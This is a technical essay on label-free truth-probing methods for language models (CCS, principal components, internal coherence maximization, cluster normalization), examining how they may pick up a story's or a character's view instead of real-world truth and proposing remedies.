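Here w is +1 if "Yes" is right in the world and −1 if "No" is, and f is the same for the story. The model marks world truth along u and in-frame truth along v, two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The numbers a and b are the strengths of the two signals. Let the world and the story disagree on 20% of questions, and let half the answers be "Yes" in each. The product w·f then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the covariance matrix of the differences, with u first and v second, is

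| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| u | a² | 0.6ab |
| v | 0.6ab | b² |

The top principal component is this matrix's leading eigenvector. A question's score is the position of its difference along that component.

| Strengths | Top component | Score | Matches the world | Matches the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 0.94u + 0.33v | 0.94w + 0.17f | 100% | 80% |
| a = 1, b = 1.5 | 0.46u + 0.89v | 0.46w + 1.33f | 80% | 100% |

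When the story's signal is stronger, the score has the sign of f on every conflict case, so the method gives the story's answer. It gives the world's answer on those cases when the world's signal is stronger. The switch is sudden and occurs at a = b, where these scores are zero. Noise in real activations would make the switch more gradual.

The story-following direction would score 80% against real-world answers. This is higher than the average for CCS in the original tests, so a researcher might well call it a truth direction. If only 1% of the questions were conflict cases, it would score 99%. Conflict cases therefore need to be scored separately.

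*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) proposes using eigenvalues to check whether a dataset isolates a single property. In the example with b = 1.5, the covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 2.72 and 0.53. The second would be zero if there were only one property, so 0.53 is clear evidence of another. But with 1% conflict cases it falls to 0.03, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. The eigenvalues also don't show which of the two properties is world truth.

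The assumption that u and v are at right angles is at least plausible, since *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that a truth probe was at right angles to a supervised probe for what people of an era believed.

CCS behaves less predictably on the same data. If the "No" half of each pair is the mirror image of the "Yes" half, the consistency term is always zero. Scaling up the probe's weights can then bring the confidence term arbitrarily close to zero along u, v or most mixtures of them. The direction CCS finds therefore depends on where the search starts and when it stops, though the loss falls sooner along a direction with a stronger signal.

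Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the link between the two methods. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" halves along some direction. After normalization both average zero, so

variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of X·Y

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, as confidence requires. The last term adds to the total when the halves fall on opposite sides of zero, as consistency requires. Directions with high variance therefore tend to have a low CCS loss. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that the two methods agree more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

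*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports a case in which a label-free method found the wrong property. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B and pairs of one true and one false statement, some affirmative and some negated. The top component had a cosine of 0.96 with a direction along which truth reverses its sign in negated statements, but only 0.16 with the general truth direction. The most salient pattern was therefore how truth combined with negation, even though every pair differed in truth.

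### A character's opinion in place of the answer

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added distractions to prompts. One task was to say whether a film review was positive or negative, and the main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They first added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. The top principal component and a clustering method separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed from one another only in their random starting weights.

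A more realistic test used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. All the label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. The results were similar on other datasets and with T5, an 11-billion-parameter model. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

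This result closely resembles finding what a character believes instead of what is true, although Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may only mark whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text. A test with a story would need to rule out the same explanation, for instance by asking about something the story implies but never states.

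In another experiment, the task was to choose a text's topic, and Alice gave no opinion on that text. The examples showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly gave the right answer. The CCS probes that gave Alice's wrong answer can't have been tracking what she believes, because she deliberately avoids the right answer. They may have been tracking whether the whole sentence was true. Each text ended by reporting her choice, in the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", and for companies the wrong choice makes that report true.

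Laurito and colleagues repeated these experiments on smaller models and found weaker effects. With Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion cut the average accuracy of CCS to 56%, but only a few probes matched her opinion instead. Her opinion was often a distraction in their other models too, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found. They couldn't reproduce the company result in any of three models. The evidence that label-free methods can miss the right answer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they find a character's view instead.

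### After a conversation or a supposition

Farquhar and colleagues ran the search on texts that already contained the distraction. Lampinen and colleagues instead ran CCS on general-knowledge questions, then used the resulting direction after the conversations about consciousness and chakras. They ran the search 100 times at the middle layer of Gemma 3 and kept the 70 runs that got at least 90% of new general questions right with no other context.

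On questions about consciousness and chakras, these directions usually beat chance when there was no prior conversation. In their main text, Lampinen and colleagues say the directions usually did worse than chance after a conversation on the same topic, while in the appendix they say the results were often at or below chance. This resembles the reversal they found with supervised probes.

After a conversation, the label-free directions also often scored below chance on general facts, where the supervised direction had mostly stayed accurate. They had apparently picked up something that matched truth only when no long conversation came first. In-frame truth can't explain the low scores, because a conversation about chakras doesn't change whether sound travels through a vacuum. The directions also can't have been tracking what the assistant would say, since Gemma still answered almost all of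 these questions correctly. Lampinen and colleagues report no label-free search after their science-fiction stories.

Schouten and colleagues came closer to testing a supposition. Their probes included CCS and their own variant of it, which looks for a boundary across which the two halves of a pair mirror each other. One of their datasets describes a picture that the model can't see, such as four children playing in water, and then asks whether it is correct to say that the children are wet. The model has only the description to go on, so it has to judge the claim relative to that description. The probes generally responded to such context, so label-free probes seem able to follow a supposition when no known fact conflicts with it, as in these examples.

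### When the prompt asks for one label and gets another

Specifying in the prompt which truth is wanted may not be enough to make a label-free method find it. Canavan and colleagues tested this with politicians' statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched its leaning better than its correctness. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of every method except one that combined many principal components.

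This may be partly because the model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, lacked the knowledge to check the claims, and recognizing a left-wing claim is much easier than checking it. But the same thing happened with online comments, where the text alone is enough to judge whether a comment is sexually explicit or toxic. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one method gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

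They also added distractions to school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when they added a note that "a professor" had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and a different tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion reduces accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three distractions. That is plausible, but they inferred salience from the drop in accuracy itself. An independent measure of salience, such as how much the activations vary with each distraction, would test this better.

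### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels instead of a direction. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives each claim in a dataset the label "True" or "False" and looks for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × [sum over claims of log P(label given the claim and all the other labelled claims)] − number of contradictions

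The probabilities come from a base model that has the other labelled claims in its prompt. α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognizes, and the second rules out calling two different answers to the same problem true. The search typically starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. The labels are ordinary words that already have meanings for the model, which gives the method a way to determine which of the two groups of claims is the true one. CCS leaves this open.

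The method worked far better than CCS. On TruthfulQA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model finetuned on the method's labels got 90.9% right, compared with 92.0% with the correct labels and 63.0% for CCS. On a task of checking maths solutions, an 8-billion-parameter model got 77.0%, compared with 78.1% with the correct labels and 67.0% for CCS.

The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because the search mostly found the facts, even though the questions also have a coherent set of wrong answers, the ones that people commonly believe. But the researchers presented each question without a story in front of it and tested no other framing.

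After the sun story, two sets of labels would be free of contradictions. One calls "people live inside the sun" true and "nobody lives inside the sun" false, and the other does the reverse. The choice between them would depend only on which set is easier for the model to predict. Once a few labels follow either the story or the facts, the model can infer that the rest should too. The random labels at the start might therefore decide the choice, although Wen and colleagues found that starting from entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA.

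They also built a task that the method was bound to fail. The correct choice was any poem that mentioned the word "sun", but the prompt asked only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. No label-free method could have found a preference that the prompt doesn't hint at and that the model doesn't associate with good poetry. The same limit applies when a question could be about either a story or the real world. Coherence among the answers to "Does anybody live inside the sun?" doesn't show whether the researcher meant the sun in the story or the real one.

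### Pointing the search at the real world

Naming the real world in the prompt helps label-free methods in some cases. Laurito and colleagues tested this on a set of claims that includes common misconceptions, using an instruction much like the one Lin and colleagues had given GPT-3. With Mistral-7B, the instruction raised the accuracy of the top principal component from 66% to 79% and that of CCS from 66% to 73%. A probe fitted to labels got 81% with or without it, so the information was evidently already there, and the instruction made it easier to find without labels. But the instruction also asked for careful research and warned against myths, so the mention of the real world may not be what helped. Canavan and colleagues' results with political statements are a reason not to rely on wording alone.

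Laurito and colleagues propose their own remedy, cluster normalization. In every prompt where Alice thinks the review is positive, "It is positive" agrees with her and "It is negative" doesn't. Normalizing these prompts separately from the ones where she thinks the review is negative subtracts out agreement with Alice, because it follows the same pattern throughout each group. The review's real sentiment varies within each group, so it remains. The method forms the groups automatically by clustering the average of each pair's two halves. This average contains what the halves share, such as Alice's opinion, and should contain little about which half is true.

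| Distraction (Mistral-7B) | Method | Usual normalization | Cluster normalization | Probe fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Top component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The gains don't always carry over. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement when the distraction was a professor's answer to a maths problem, and Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it is simulating. Their method would probably help little with a story, because clustering would likely group questions by topic or by story. Within such a group the story's answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", so in-frame truth would remain along with world truth.

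A researcher could instead form the groups by hand, using only questions whose answer in the story is "yes", such as "Is the sun a star?" and "Do people live inside the sun?" In the worked example, f is then +1 for every question, so normalization removes it, while w still varies. The researcher needs to know what happens in the story but not what is true in the world. Canavan and colleagues found mixed evidence for this reasoning. When every maths solution in the training data was correct, CCS and the top component did much worse, as they should if normalization had removed correctness. But when every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

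Researchers can also mix frames in the data. Adding an equal number of questions with no story in front cuts the share of conflict cases from 20% to 10%. If the story's signal is stronger, the top component still follows the story on every conflict case, so its score on world truth rises to 90% without any real improvement. It would be better to ask the same question after two stories that give opposite answers and average the differences. The story terms then cancel, leaving a·w·u. This works only if the model represents world truth the same way after both stories, and the supervised results from long conversations make that doubtful.

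For CCS, a researcher could instead add a term to the loss that penalizes a probe for changing its answer when the story changes. A probe for in-frame truth would then be penalized on every conflict case. But a probe for popular belief would avoid the penalty, since a widespread misconception doesn't depend on the story either.

The most direct remedy is to label a few conflict cases and use them to choose among the directions that a search returns. Labels on ordinary facts can't do this, because both kinds of truth match them. Suppose one candidate direction gives the real-world answer on 80% of conflict cases and another on only 20%. Choosing whichever gets the majority of nine labelled cases right would pick the first about 98% of the time. Canavan and colleagues tried a related method, weighting many directions by how accurately they identified the larger of two numbers. This helped only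 partly, and their easy questions contained no conflicts with the distraction. Conflict cases from fiction are easy to label, since everyone knows, for example, that the sun is uninhabited. However, a direction chosen this way could still follow human opinion on questions that no human can answer, which are the questions researchers want label-free methods for.

Label-free methods already rely on human judgment, so using labels for this purpose is a smaller change than it may seem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* counts the choice of pairs as supervision, since writing one true and one false statement requires knowing which is which. Yes-no questions avoid that problem, but somebody still has to choose questions with clear answers and word the prompt. Researchers often use labels later too. Lampinen and colleagues used them to discard 30 of their 100 runs, and Canavan and colleagues used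 them to choose which layer to read. Whoever writes the questions about the sun story also decides how many of the story's answers conflict with the facts, and therefore how high a probe that follows the story will score on truth about the world.
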